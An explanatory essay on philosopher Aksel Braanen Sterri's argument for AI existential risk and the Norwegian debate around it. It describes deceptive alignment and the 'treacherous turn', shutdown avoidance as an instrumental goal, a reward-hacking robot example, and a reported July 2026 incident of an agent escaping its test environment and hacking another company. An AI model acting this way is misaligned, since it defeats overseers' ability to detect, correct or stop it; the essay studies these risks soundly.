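# Aksel Braanen Sterri's case for taking existential risk from advanced AI seriously

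## Aksel Braanen Sterri and the claim that AI could end humanity

Aksel Braanen Sterri is a Norwegian philosopher and former newspaper columnist who writes on applied ethics and the politics of artificial intelligence (AI; in Norwegian, *kunstig intelligens* or KI). He and a number of other philosophers hold that AI much more capable than people could threaten humanity's survival, and they ask what politics can do about it. His most direct text on the subject is about how to achieve a lasting international ban on the most advanced AI research.

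He came to the subject from political science and medical ethics. A September 2022 CV on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Oslo (2006–2009, with a minor in economics) and a master's degree (2009–2012) with a thesis on the welfare state and happiness. Before 2017 he also worked as an analyst in the Norwegian Labour Party, as an editor at an encyclopaedia, and as a columnist and opinion page editor at what his University of Oxford profile describes as Norway's second-biggest newspaper. He did his doctorate in philosophy, also in Oslo, from 2017 to 2021. In his thesis, *The ethics of delicate deals*, he examined what people owe to those who take part in morally sensitive market transactions, and in an article from the same period he argued that states should buy kidneys. He visited the Oxford Uehiro Centre for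 Practical Ethics in 2017 and 2019 and spent 2019–2020 at Harvard on a Fulbright grant. He then took a postdoctoral post at OsloMet, a university in Oslo, with a project on the ethics of contagion.

Little of this concerns AI, apart from a handbook chapter on the ethics of sex robots that he wrote with Brian Earp. By 21 September 2023 the emphasis had changed. In *Bærekraftig maskinlæring* ("Sustainable machine learning"), slides for a seminar at the research institute SINTEF, Sterri (2023) listed "various forms of risk" connected with AI among the things he worked on. He introduced himself there as *fagsjef*, or head of research, at Senter for langsiktig politikk, a newly started think tank now called Langsikt. He still held the post in June 2024, when Langsikt and the law firm EY named him as a contributor to their guide to AI risk for Norwegian organisations.

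Sterri's latest dated affiliation is the University of Oslo, given in *Automation and Its Discontents*, a journal article he wrote with Peder Skjelbred. The article cites research from 2025, so it dates from that year or later. The commercial data site Funnelfeedr also lists him as *fagsjef* in its undated entry *Senter for langsiktig politikk AS*, but this is too little evidence to tell whether he has left Langsikt or holds both positions.

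### The central claim

AI may become so capable that people can no longer control it. If such a system's goals conflict with human survival, humanity could end. Sterri thinks this danger is serious enough to justify looking for political remedies, including a ban, as well as technical ones.

Sterri and Skjelbred take their account of the danger from earlier work, chiefly *AI Survival Stories* by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, and focus their own discussion on strategy. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarise the underlying worry in *AI Safety*. They write that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity. The destruction could be intended or accidental, and could come from a system with the wrong goals or from people who misuse one.

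Four terms recur in this literature, and each is narrower than it sounds.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Survival under a tyranny that can never be removed would therefore count, but a disaster that kills a million people would not if societies later recovered. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and several colleagues (2023) define "AI existential safety" as the effort to keep AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral weight to human extinction.

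Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human ability in practically every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. The word's meaning has become less clear in 2026 because the Trump administration has told US federal agencies to use it for AI in general. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, objected in an interview with the Norwegian technology site kode24 (Rognsvåg, 2026, *Ut mot Trumps KI-omdøping*). He said that calling AI super does not make it more intelligent, and that superintelligence in the proper sense does not exist yet.

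Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The way developers build these systems helps explain why alignment is hard. In older AI, programmers wrote the rules. Today, as Langsikt and EY explain, developers let the model form its own rules by rewarding it during training for the results they want. For example, a model learns to find tumours by going through images with and without them and getting a reward for each correct guess. Developers choose the reward, but they do not write the resulting rules and often cannot read them.

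Suppose a family buys a cleaning robot and trains it to keep the kitchen floor free of crumbs, using a ceiling camera to count them. The family expects it to sweep, but it could also keep crumbs off the floor by locking the kitchen door at mealtimes, or bring the count to zero by covering the camera with a tea towel. The robot has no ill will. It does what the reward favours, and the reward left out nearly everything the family cared about. With a kitchen robot this is a nuisance, and someone switches it off and tries again.

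Loss of control means that last step fails and people can no longer correct, stop or replace the system. While people still have control, misalignment is a fault they can repair. The existential worry is about a system that is misaligned, beyond human control, and capable enough to harm humanity as a whole.

### Claims that sound similar

One can accept all of this and still think extinction is unlikely. Sterri and Skjelbred don't assign it a probability. When they set out the moral objection to their own strategy, they describe the outcomes the strategy is meant to prevent as "highly uncertain but catastrophic", and they concede that a ban may prove unnecessary. Their case requires the risk to be large enough to act on, but extinction need not be more likely than not.

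They also do not say that the end is close. The article gives no year for the danger, and part of its argument depends on there being some time left. The two authors reason that AI companies need money from investors, who want to see products that sell, so rapid automation of jobs may well come before any model threatens humanity through misalignment. They offer this as plausible, not as established, in answer to the objection that dangerous systems could arrive first. It will not reassure someone who expects a sudden leap inside a laboratory. Readers could share the central claim whether they expect extinction within a few years or think it is at least a century away.

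In the article, the systems that would pose an existential risk are those powerful enough to act against people successfully, not today's chatbots. Burden and colleagues also place the risk mainly with future systems, more capable and more general than those of 2023, but they add that the field moves extremely fast, a caveat that matters more three years later. The claim leaves open where between present systems and superintelligence the danger begins, and a model could be hard to stop without outperforming people at everything. Sterri also uses present systems as evidence of how much knowledge work AI can already take over.

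Some philosophers ask whether it would be so bad if AI systems with moral status of their own carried on after humanity. Sterri and Skjelbred mention this question in a footnote but deliberately leave it aside, and assume the goal of avoiding catastrophe for human beings.

### Sterri's own texts, and Langsikt's

Readers can follow Sterri's thinking about AI in three of his own texts: a blog post, the seminar slides and the journal article. None is a newspaper column, or cites or reprints one, so they are not evidence of what he has argued in the press.

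The blog post *AI and the Transition Paradox* came first. It appeared on Oxford's practical ethics blog without a date, but Langsikt later cited it as from 2022. Sterri argues that if AI replaces workers, they will lose the bargaining power that earlier generations used to win the welfare state, and with it the means of securing a decent life without work. He calls the result dystopian if nobody solves the problem, and doubts that democracy would survive it. He does not mention extinction. A permanent loss of power by ordinary people could arguably count as an existential risk under the wide definition, which includes drastic damage to humanity's future, but Sterri does not make that argument in the post.

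The slides from September 2023 deal mostly with electricity and emissions. Sterri put AI's share of the world's power consumption at about 0.2 per cent, and said that if the explosive growth in computing continued, AI would use the equivalent of 17 to 267 per cent of present world consumption in 2030. His preferred remedy was a carbon tax combined with green subsidies. The conclusion adds that there are reasons unrelated to climate to control the most powerful AI models, but the slides do not explain them. The journal article is the first of the three to focus on human survival.

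Langsikt's institutional texts need separate treatment, since Sterri's position there does not make him the author of everything it publishes. Funnelfeedr dates the organisation's founding to 2023, which fits Sterri's description of it that autumn as newly started. In *CV*, Raabe (2025), a senior adviser at Langsikt, calls it a nonpartisan policy think tank in Oslo. Its managing director is Eirik Mofoss, an engineer.

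Senter for langsiktig politikk set out its early position in a submission to the Norwegian government on 30 November 2023, *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023). The think tank sorts the problems into three groups. Misuse covers people who employ AI for cyberattacks, weapons, surveillance or manipulation. Accidents come from systems that do not behave as intended, for instance in critical infrastructure or nuclear weapons systems. Structural problems include discrimination, races between states or companies, and economic upheaval, for which the think tank cites Sterri's blog post. It devotes one sentence to humanity as a whole, writing that many experts fear very serious consequences if systems become highly capable before anyone can make them safe. It also gives a good short explanation of why that might happen. Developers understand the training process well but the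 resulting models poorly, it argues, and most recent progress has come from more data and computing power, so the gap between what developers can build and what they understand keeps growing.

Most of Langsikt's work is about more ordinary matters than human extinction. The guide it wrote with EY divides the risks to an organisation into legal, ethical, value, task and disruption risk, the last of which concerns the survival of the business. In 2026 its best-known product was the Ten AI Commandments, which an expert group of 15 people wrote on commission. They were modelled on the Ten Oil Commandments of 1971, the principles by which Norway set out to manage its petroleum. ANE, an association of Nordic engineers, summarises the AI commandments in *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026), an interview with Mofoss. In that summary, they cover topics ranging from welfare and foreign policy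 to data, research and meaning at work, and none mentions extinction or loss of control. Sterri's article with Skjelbred goes well beyond these institutional texts, and it would be a mistake to read it as the think tank's programme.

### The debate in Norway

Norwegian readers had met the question years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Jørgensen (2016) raised it in the trade paper Computerworld, in *Klarer vi å kontrollere kunstig superintelligens?* ("Can we manage to control artificial superintelligence?"). Jan Arne Telle, a computer scientist at the University of Bergen, also starts from headlines about a superintelligence threatening human existence in *Den nye maskinlæringen*. He says that anyone who wants to deal with such questions must first understand the machines, and asks in his subtitle whether they are artificial intelligence or "just good tools". The public broadcaster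 NRK has also aired the dispute. A record at the research institute NR is titled *Bør vi frykte en KI-basert superintelligens, eller er dette bare alarmisme?* ("Should we fear an AI-based superintelligence, or is this just alarmism?").

Two public bodies, the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) and the Norwegian Human Rights Institution, published a joint report on superintelligence, power and human rights in December 2025. It presents four scenarios for 2030, in which superintelligence is governed by companies, states, global institutions, or "everyone (and no one)". The Norwegian edition (Teknologirådet, 2025) opens with a line from Karel Čapek's novel *War with the Newts*, to the effect that the planet has no room for two tendencies that both try to master the world.

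The two bodies define superintelligence loosely, as machine intelligence that surpasses human capabilities, and they reason about control much as Sterri does. They hold that control matters even though superintelligence is not guaranteed to arrive, because losing control could have severe consequences. But their conclusions differ from his. They conclude that if companies run the systems, people's rights come to depend on contract terms; that if the state runs them, its power may grow too strong for democracy; and that single countries probably cannot regulate the technology alone. The Norwegian Board of Technology asks whether people can keep control over such systems, but most of its analysis concerns who should have it. Three of the four scenarios assume that somebody has control, whereas the existential worry is that nobody will.

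By the autumn of 2026 the argument had moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *KI-agenter*, an editor's commentary in Computerworld Norway, Stenseng (2026) asked whether they meant doomsday or an evasive manoeuvre, and complained that he had seldom seen so many opinions on something that only a small elite knows much about. Nine days later, Goodwin protested over the word "superintelligence". His protest fairly corrects anyone who treats present systems as superintelligent, but it does not count against Sterri, whose claim is about what happens if superintelligent systems come to exist.

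## How superhuman AI could escape human control

The argument behind Sterri's claim has four steps. Neither his blog post nor the article with Skjelbred numbers them, but the two texts together contain them all:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability at most tasks.
2. The goals of such systems may differ from the goals of people.
3. People may not notice the difference, or may be unable to correct it.
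4. Where the goals conflict, the more capable party decides.

If all four steps hold, humanity's future depends on goals that nobody chose or can change. Each step assumes the earlier ones, so the third is about systems that are already superhuman and misaligned. Three of the four steps contain the word "may", so the argument establishes that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

Sterri defends only the fourth of these steps at length. In the blog post, he calls the first "the prevailing story" among both optimists and pessimists and says it "can and should be challenged", but then assumes it. He and Skjelbred take the second from other philosophers. The third appears only in their article, in a few sentences on deceptive alignment, where a system behaves as intended while it is weak or watched, although its goals differ. His defence of the fourth is in the blog post, where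 it is about ordinary workers losing out to other people.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use only two premises in *AI Survival Stories*: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They count a system as "extremely powerful" if it has the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Their first premise therefore includes Sterri's fourth step, since a system that could not prevail against people would not count as extremely powerful. Their second premise is then that a system able to destroy humanity would do so, and Sterri's steps 2 and 3 give reasons to think it might.

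### What is supposed to surpass people

*Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (2026) ("The importance of precision in the AI debate"), a post on the teaching blog of Norway's Nord universitet, raises an objection that applies to the first word of the argument, "KI" (AI). It says the word has become a *sekkebegrep*, a catch-all term. "KI" covers spellcheckers, spam filters and simple models that predict electricity prices, as well as ChatGPT and visions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person. People who use one word for all of these lose sight of how much the risks differ.

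This is a fair criticism of the opening of Sterri's blog post, where "artificial intelligence" becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks and he does not specify which kind. Nobody can extrapolate from spam filters to superintelligence. But the argument does not need the word "AI". Replacing it with "a computer system that can plan, write software and act on its own for long periods" makes the first premise a prediction that can turn out true or false. Cappelen and colleagues' definition by capability does the same. Sterri's article with Skjelbred is also more specific than the blog post. They write about frontier research and cite a Google DeepMind model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of extremely difficult questions from many disciplines, to show that current models can partly replace knowledge workers. An exam score is decent evidence about office work but weak evidence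 of whether a system could act successfully against people.

The term "intelligence" is also a problem, because learning, reasoning, language and creativity may not add up to a single quantity. If they don't, "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. Cappelen and colleagues take this objection seriously and give two replies. The first is that superintelligence can be understood as speed alone, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a being that has ordinary human thoughts but computes a trillion times faster. The second is that AI could be dangerous without superintelligence. Millions of AI systems, each only as able as a person, could run large parts of the economy and the weapons systems, and strategic competition between them and people could end in destruction. If the second reply is right, Sterri's first premise is stronger than his argument needs.

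Cappelen and colleagues give two reasons to expect such systems. One is scaling laws, the finding that accuracy improves predictably as developers use more computing power. The other is the prospect of AI systems improving AI systems at a growing rate. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answer that planning will not emerge from scaling, and others expect developers to run short of human text to train on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these objections concern the next few decades, while their thesis covers a few thousand years. That answers the objections to their thesis but helps Sterri less, because a danger a thousand years away would hardly justify the campaign he and Skjelbred propose.

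### Goals without wishes

The second premise attributes goals to machines, which some Norwegian academics think is a confusion. Bjørnar Tessem, a professor at the University of Bergen, wrote in the business daily Dagens Næringsliv in 2023: "Machines do not think; they compute". UiB's *Bjørnar Tessem in Dagens Næringsliv* quotes him as finding it unfortunate that serious researchers portray AI as human-like and attribute good and bad human qualities to it. The post from Nord universitet similarly says that the verbs *forstår*, *tenker* and *vil* ("understands", "thinks" and "wants") confuse more than they clarify.

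The reply to Tessem is that a system can pursue harmful goals without being conscious. A goal here is a result that a system's behaviour tends to bring about in many different circumstances, even when something gets in the way. A heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting an aircraft because it changes course when the aircraft does. It endangers the pilot without hating him. Tessem's claim that machines compute is compatible with this argument, since the missile stays on course by computing.

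His warning still has some use, because talk of what an AI "wants" tempts people to assume it has a human temperament, with ambition, resentment and a fear of death. The second premise does not justify that assumption. Cappelen and colleagues name two sources of conflict that do not depend on temperament. Resources are scarce, so land and energy used for one goal are not available for another. People also plan to control AI, and a system that they switch off or retrain will achieve less of whatever it was pursuing. Avoiding shutdown could therefore help an AI achieve almost any goal.

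Both reasons assume that trained systems have goals in the sense that the missile does, and that these goals stay the same from one situation to the next. An engineer designed the missile to follow heat, but nobody designs a language model's goals that directly. A model that pursues one thing in one conversation and something else in the next may have no lasting goals. The second premise depends on whether trained systems have such goals, an empirical question that the dispute about consciousness doesn't help answer.

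### Why nobody might notice

The most useful Norwegian text on the third premise is the November 2023 submission from the think tank Senter for langsiktig politikk. The think tank argues that because developers understand their own models poorly, they have no robust methods for making sure that models behave as intended in new situations. It gives two signs that developers also struggle to predict what their models will be able to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that until the company trained GPT-5, predicting its abilities was "en morsom gjettelek" ("a fun guessing game"). And people sometimes discover abilities in a model long after its release. The paper that the think tank cites for this showed that language models could solve harder problems when users had them write out the intermediate steps.

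A trained model is harder to correct than an ordinary program because its developers cannot read the rules inside it. A programmer who finds a fault can look for the line that causes it, change it and know what has changed, whereas a developer who sees a model misbehave trains it further and checks whether the misbehaviour has stopped. If it has, the training may have removed the cause, or it may have removed the symptom only in the situations the developer tested. The situation that matters most for Sterri's argument, in which a system has enough power to resist correction, is new by definition, and nobody can rehearse it safely.

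The submission does not claim that much, and it does not discuss systems that hide what they are doing. Poor understanding is also a weaker premise than it may seem, because someone who cannot interpret a model cannot show that it is either safe or dangerous.

Deceptive alignment could keep developers from noticing that a system is misaligned until it is too powerful to correct. Suppose training has produced a system that can model its own situation and has goals its developers did not intend. While the system is weak, acting on those goals would lead the developers to retrain it or shut it down, so it serves its goals better by behaving well. Passing a test is then not evidence of alignment, because the misaligned system is as likely to pass as an aligned one. Once the system is strong enough that correction would fail, it no longer has a reason to behave well, so it stops doing so. Bostrom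 called this the "treacherous turn".

Sterri and Skjelbred discuss deception only to show that it may be futile to wait for an accident that alarms the public. They also borrow an image from the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that dangerous AI may have no "fire alarm". Without a shared signal, everyone can keep waiting for someone else to act. But the comparison leaves out that a deceptive AI, unlike a fire, could hide the signs of danger until people can no longer stop it.

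They say only that dangerous models "may" behave this way, and they give no example. The scenario also depends heavily on timing. If a system starts to conceal things while it is still clumsy, its developers will probably catch it and be warned. The turn can come as a complete surprise only if the system is good at concealment by the time it has goals it needs to conceal.

### When the stronger party decides

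Sterri takes his own comparison for the fourth premise from labour history, which is the basis for his blog post's warning about lost bargaining power. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker, that societies provide welfare more or less automatically as they grow richer. Working people had power, he argues, because they could stop production by striking, elites feared revolution after the one in Russia in 1917, full employment strengthened workers' bargaining position, and states needed them as soldiers. He asks of people who have only their votes left, "If someone moves to take their rights away, how will they resist?"

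This explains powerlessness to a general reader better than a story about robots would, because it requires no malice or battle, only a stronger party that can get along without the weaker one. But the "someone" in Sterri's question is a human being who uses AI as an instrument. The argument supports the fourth premise, as stated above, only if the AI system itself is the stronger party. Sterri does not argue this in the post, so a reader could accept everything in it and still think that misaligned AI is a fantasy.

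The Čapek passage that Teknologirådet chose for its report is blunter, ending "Den ene må vike. Vi vet alle hvilken" ("One must give way. We all know which"). It presents AI as a party in its own right, but it also suggests a struggle for mastery. The argument doesn't need such a struggle, because competition for the same land and energy would be enough.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. They find four main routes, which they call survival stories, and each blocks one of the first three steps of the argument.

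| Survival story | What happens | Step that fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | 1 | Recent progress, talent and money all point the other way |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | 1 | Development is a race, and no single party can stop it |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | 2 | Scarce resources and human plans for control bring goals into conflict |
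| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 3 | Ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards |

Sterri's four steps end with AI making the decisions, which is not yet an existential catastrophe by the standard Cappelen and colleagues use. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of the ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They exclude what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. To show that AI control would lead to destruction, the argument needs a further claim about what the AI's goals are, since "different from ours" describes a great many goals.

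Cappelen and colleagues think their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must now say which of the four stories they are relying on. This demand is useful, but sceptics can ask in return why destruction should be the default when all four stories fail.

The four stories are based on the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. If each of the four safeguards fails with probability 0.5 and the failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or one in sixteen.

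If the safeguards' failures share a cause, all four can be much more likely to fail together. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, advanced AI is hard to manage and each safeguard fails with probability 0.9. In the other, it is easy to manage and each fails with probability 0.1. Each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but the probability that all four fail is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 in the hard world and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 in the easy one. The average is about 0.33, roughly five times the earlier figure. If the four safeguards always succeed or fail together, the probability that all of them fail rises to 0.5.

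Cappelen and colleagues deal with this by asking how likely each safeguard is to hold given that the earlier ones have failed. They picture a castaway waiting for a boat from either of two companies, who needs to know the chance that the second company sends a boat if the first does not. In the two-world example, the second safeguard fails with probability 0.82 once the first has failed, so assuming a probability of 0.5 would be far too optimistic.

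Deceptive alignment could plausibly cause three of the four layers of protection to fail together. It would make alignment work look successful when it was not, and leave overseers with nothing to detect. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that it would also remove the accidents that might persuade the public to support a ban.

### A break-out in July 2026

According to *KI-topp dypt bekymret* ("AI chief deeply worried"), a September 2026 news agency report in Teknisk Ukeblad, an OpenAI agent broke out of the company's controlled environments during a safety test in July and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in an essay that this was one of two developments that particularly worried him. The other was that AI models now help build their successors, a process he thinks has sped up since the summer.

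The incident supports the first premise in one field, because a system that gets out of one company's test environment and into another company's systems has real offensive ability. It also shows that Nord universitet's description of ChatGPT and its rivals as statistical text generators offers little reassurance. That may describe how a model produces its output, but an agent's output includes commands that other computers carry out.

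The evidence for the second premise is weaker. The agent may have had a lasting goal that conflicted with its developers' intentions, or it may have pursued its immediate task in a way they had not ruled out, like the robot that covers the camera with a tea towel. The break-in is consistent with both explanations, but only the first fits the kind of system that Sterri and Skjelbred worry about.

The case offers evidence both for and against the third premise. The containment failed, as one would expect if developers cannot foresee how their models behave in new situations. But people discovered the failure, and the Norwegian trade press reported it within two months. It was not a treacherous turn, and it counts against the idea that AI systems will give no warning before they become dangerous. The case does not show that the next failure will be as visible, since a successful deception would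 not have made the news. It also does not test the fourth premise, since Amodei fears that humanity will lose control if companies do not slow down, but does not say that this happened in July.

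## What to do when nobody knows how large the risk is

Evan Hubinger, who leads model alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Resvoll (2026) reported his estimate that September in *Kan KI utslette oss?* ("Can AI wipe us out?"), an article for the Norwegian technology site Digi. Sterri gives no figure in his blog post, his seminar slides or his article with Skjelbred. The four-step argument doesn't include one either, so anyone who wants to act on it must do so without knowing how large the risk is.

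### Probability in Sterri's texts

Sterri gives no range for human survival, though he is willing to give numbers for other uncertain forecasts. In his slides, the upper end of his range for AI's electricity use in 2030 was almost sixteen times the lower end. He also allowed there that growth might slow, or that new hardware might suddenly make computing more efficient.

The blog post opens by referring to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of AI experts. That question is about timing, and researchers could agree on a date without agreeing that the result would be dangerous. Sterri's think tank, Senter for langsiktig politikk, appeals to worried researchers in its 2023 submission to the government. To support its sentence about experts who fear very serious consequences, it cites a 2022 expert survey and a public statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American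 organisation, but gives no percentage. Widespread worry among experts is a reason to study the danger, but a finance ministry can't use it to work out how much to spend.

Even so, the journal article contains a lot of reasoning about probability. Sterri and Skjelbred ask whether safety work could increase existential risk by making the public complacent, and whether mass unemployment could make an international ban less likely. Much of this reasoning is about whether a probability rises or falls, which doesn't require an estimate of how large the risk is. If two strategies cost the same and one removes a fifth of the risk while the other removes a tenth, the first is better whether the risk is 10 per cent or one in a million. The size of the risk matters when the costs differ, or when deciding whether either strategy is worth pursuing. Sterri and Skjelbred don't address that last question,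 and they make no overall moral case for any strategy.

### Expected value, precaution or irreversibility

Sterri never says which principle should guide a decision when the probability is unknown. At least three would fit what he has written, and they would commit him to different things.

Someone who reasons by expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest sum. Sterri comes closest to this in his slides, where he examines an approach borrowed from Norway's National Transport Plan, in which the state puts the projects with the greatest benefit to society first. He suggests that this approach might help control the most powerful AI models, but recognizes that officials would struggle to judge what each application is worth and that delay could be harmful. Judging worth is even harder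 when extinction is possible, since nobody has past cases to learn from. If Sterri is reasoning by expected value, he needs to give readers a probability, or at least a range. He would also have to count any medicines and wealth lost through a ban, and give up the ban if the probability turned out to be low enough.

Under a precautionary approach, a credible threat of catastrophe justifies action before anyone has shown how likely it is. This fits the article's phrase "highly uncertain but catastrophic outcomes". Sterri would then not need to estimate the probability, but he would need a test of what counts as credible, because otherwise any frightening story would justify action. Precaution also gives poor guidance when the remedy is dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the rapid automation they hope to exploit might make nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely. A rule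 against risking catastrophe could therefore forbid their strategy as well as the AI research.

Another reason for caution is that extinction, unlike a mistaken ban, can't be undone. This favours measures that keep later choices open, so a moratorium would be easier to defend than a permanent prohibition. The article partly fits this reasoning, since its authors count temporary moratoria as bans and would prefer reliable alignment and control to a blanket ban. But even a temporary measure may be hard to reverse safely. The authors warn that if governments banned only the use of AI and later lifted the ban, much more capable models could enter society all at once.

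Expected-value reasoning is probably closest to the article's approach, because its authors repeatedly weigh one risk against another. This is an inference from their method, as they do not state it as a principle.

### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation does not come from Sterri. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction equals 82 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance equals 8,200. These figures are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In this simple case, the actual number of deaths would be either zero or 8.2 billion.

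A measure is worth its cost when

probability × share of the risk removed × loss > cost.

Suppose society will pay $1 million to save a life, which puts the loss at $8,200 trillion. A testing programme costs $1 billion and removes a thousandth of the risk. A worldwide ban on the most advanced research costs $20 trillion in lost output and removes half of the risk. All these inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves.

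| Probability of extinction | Value of the testing programme (cost $1 billion) | Value of the ban (cost $20 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $820 billion | $410 trillion |
| 1% | $82 billion | $41 trillion |
| 0.1% | $8.2 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| One in a million | $8.2 million | $4.1 billion |

The testing programme is worth its cost at every probability from 10 per cent down to 0.1 per cent, and breaks even at about 0.012 per cent. The ban is worth its cost at 10 per cent and 1 per cent but not at 0.1 per cent, and breaks even at about 0.49 per cent. The unknown probability therefore matters fairly little to the case for cheap measures, but the case for an expensive ban depends on it. This is a problem for Sterri, because his article is about how to get a ban.

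A measure that increases the risk is not worth taking at any probability of catastrophe, and the higher the probability, the more harm the measure does. Sterri and Skjelbred raise this possibility about reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training. The technique arguably made AI systems useful enough to sell, and so may have sped up their development. A government would do well to check that its safety programme reduces the risk before arguing over whether that risk is 1 or 10 per cent.

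The calculation also leaves out people who are not yet born. In discussing a carbon tax, Sterri included what future generations would be willing to pay, and extinction would deprive them of everything. If including them makes the loss a hundred times larger, the ban is worth $410 trillion at a probability of 0.1 per cent, far more than it costs. People who agree on the probability can therefore still disagree about the ban if they disagree about whether to count future generations.

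### Tiny probabilities and invented ones

Critics of this kind of reasoning object that a large enough loss can make any precaution look worthwhile, however improbable the danger. In an extreme version, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying, but he can always name a reward big enough to outweigh your doubt.

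The bottom row of the table is a partial answer to this objection. At a probability of one in a million, the billion-dollar testing programme is worth only $8.2 million, so a calculation limited to people now alive does not justify every precaution. The objection is much stronger against someone who counts trillions of possible future people, because the loss then has no obvious limit. Such a person could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but would have to defend the threshold. Sterri avoids the problem if the true probability is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate.

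That reply deals with tiny probabilities but not with invented ones, and 10 per cent could be invented too. It helps to work backwards from the break-even point. A sceptic has to be confident that the probability is below 0.49 per cent to reject the ban in the example, and below 0.012 per cent to reject the testing programme. This still requires judgement, but not an exact figure. The method can't replace evidence, because anyone can just as easily invent a probability that the ban itself will lead to disaster.

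Some of the evidence concerns how AI could kill everyone. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a May 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, Vermeer argues that "a little math" shows extinction would not be that easy. Kristian Wold, of the Norwegian non-profit Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), told Resvoll that nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would do it. He compared this to predicting every move the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would use to beat him, which he could do only if he were as good as Carlsen. He mentioned a deadly virus and large numbers of small autonomous drones as theoretical possibilities, but called this speculation.

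Wold is right that one can predict a defeat without predicting the moves. But in chess the two sides start with equal forces, and Carlsen has a long record of winning. Killing 8.2 billion people spread across the planet may be more like playing from a position that even Carlsen could not win. An estimate of the risk therefore has to account for how hard the task is as well as how clever the system is.

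### Extinction and present harms

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but puts more urgent harms first, especially since researchers have limited resources. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the organisation AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), say they take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions, both optimistic and pessimistic, undermine effective governance.

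The quarrel is partly between two professional communities, AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently begun working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing, until he learned that the communities "despise each other".

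In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), Sætra and Danaher distinguish evaluating particular risks from the politics of risk. They warn that without a proper discussion, society may end up managing neither short-term nor long-term risks. The distraction objection mainly concerns the politics of risk. Newspapers may write too much about extinction and too little about discriminatory software, but that does not affect whether a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous.

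The probability of extinction does matter for budgets, where programmes compete for the same money. Suppose that $1 billion spent on safer medical software would certainly save 2,000 lives. If the probability of extinction is 0.1 per cent, the testing programme in the example saves 8,200 expected lives and is the better use of the money. At 0.01 per cent, it saves only 820, so the money should go to medical software. People who want to put present harms first can therefore be right without dismissing the existential risk, if its probability is low enough or the available safety measures are weak enough.

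Some measures address both present harms and existential risk. Senter for langsiktig politikk asked the government for a register of AI accidents and for public investigations of serious ones, like those by Norway's accident investigation authority. These measures would help hospital patients harmed by a faulty model and researchers looking for early signs of lost control.

Present harms and catastrophic risk may also be connected. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how harms such as disinformation and growing concentration of wealth and power could make one another worse until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. Sterri's blog post on lost bargaining power fits this model well, since he also expects unemployment to cut tax revenue. If Bales is right, work on present harms is also work on catastrophic risk. But this answer to the objection relies on a different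 route to catastrophe and does not support the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy may involve letting workers suffer so that they mobilise. Critics could therefore accuse them of using a present harm, which is more serious than the complaint that they overlook one.

### Norwegian researchers in September 2026

The public argument intensified when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with human lives. Hubinger then said that the company sincerely believes AI could wipe out humanity, and gave his own estimate. On 17 September, Brown (2026) told American readers in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the industry thought it could happen within the decade. Digi published its article the same day, putting the question to Norwegian experts.

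Wold's view was the closest to Sterri's. He would not rule out extinction, and said that autonomous systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones would be ominous. He pointed to incidents that summer in which AI agents had acted outside the limits people had set. If such systems become much smarter and remain hard to control, he said, the potential for harm could be enormous.

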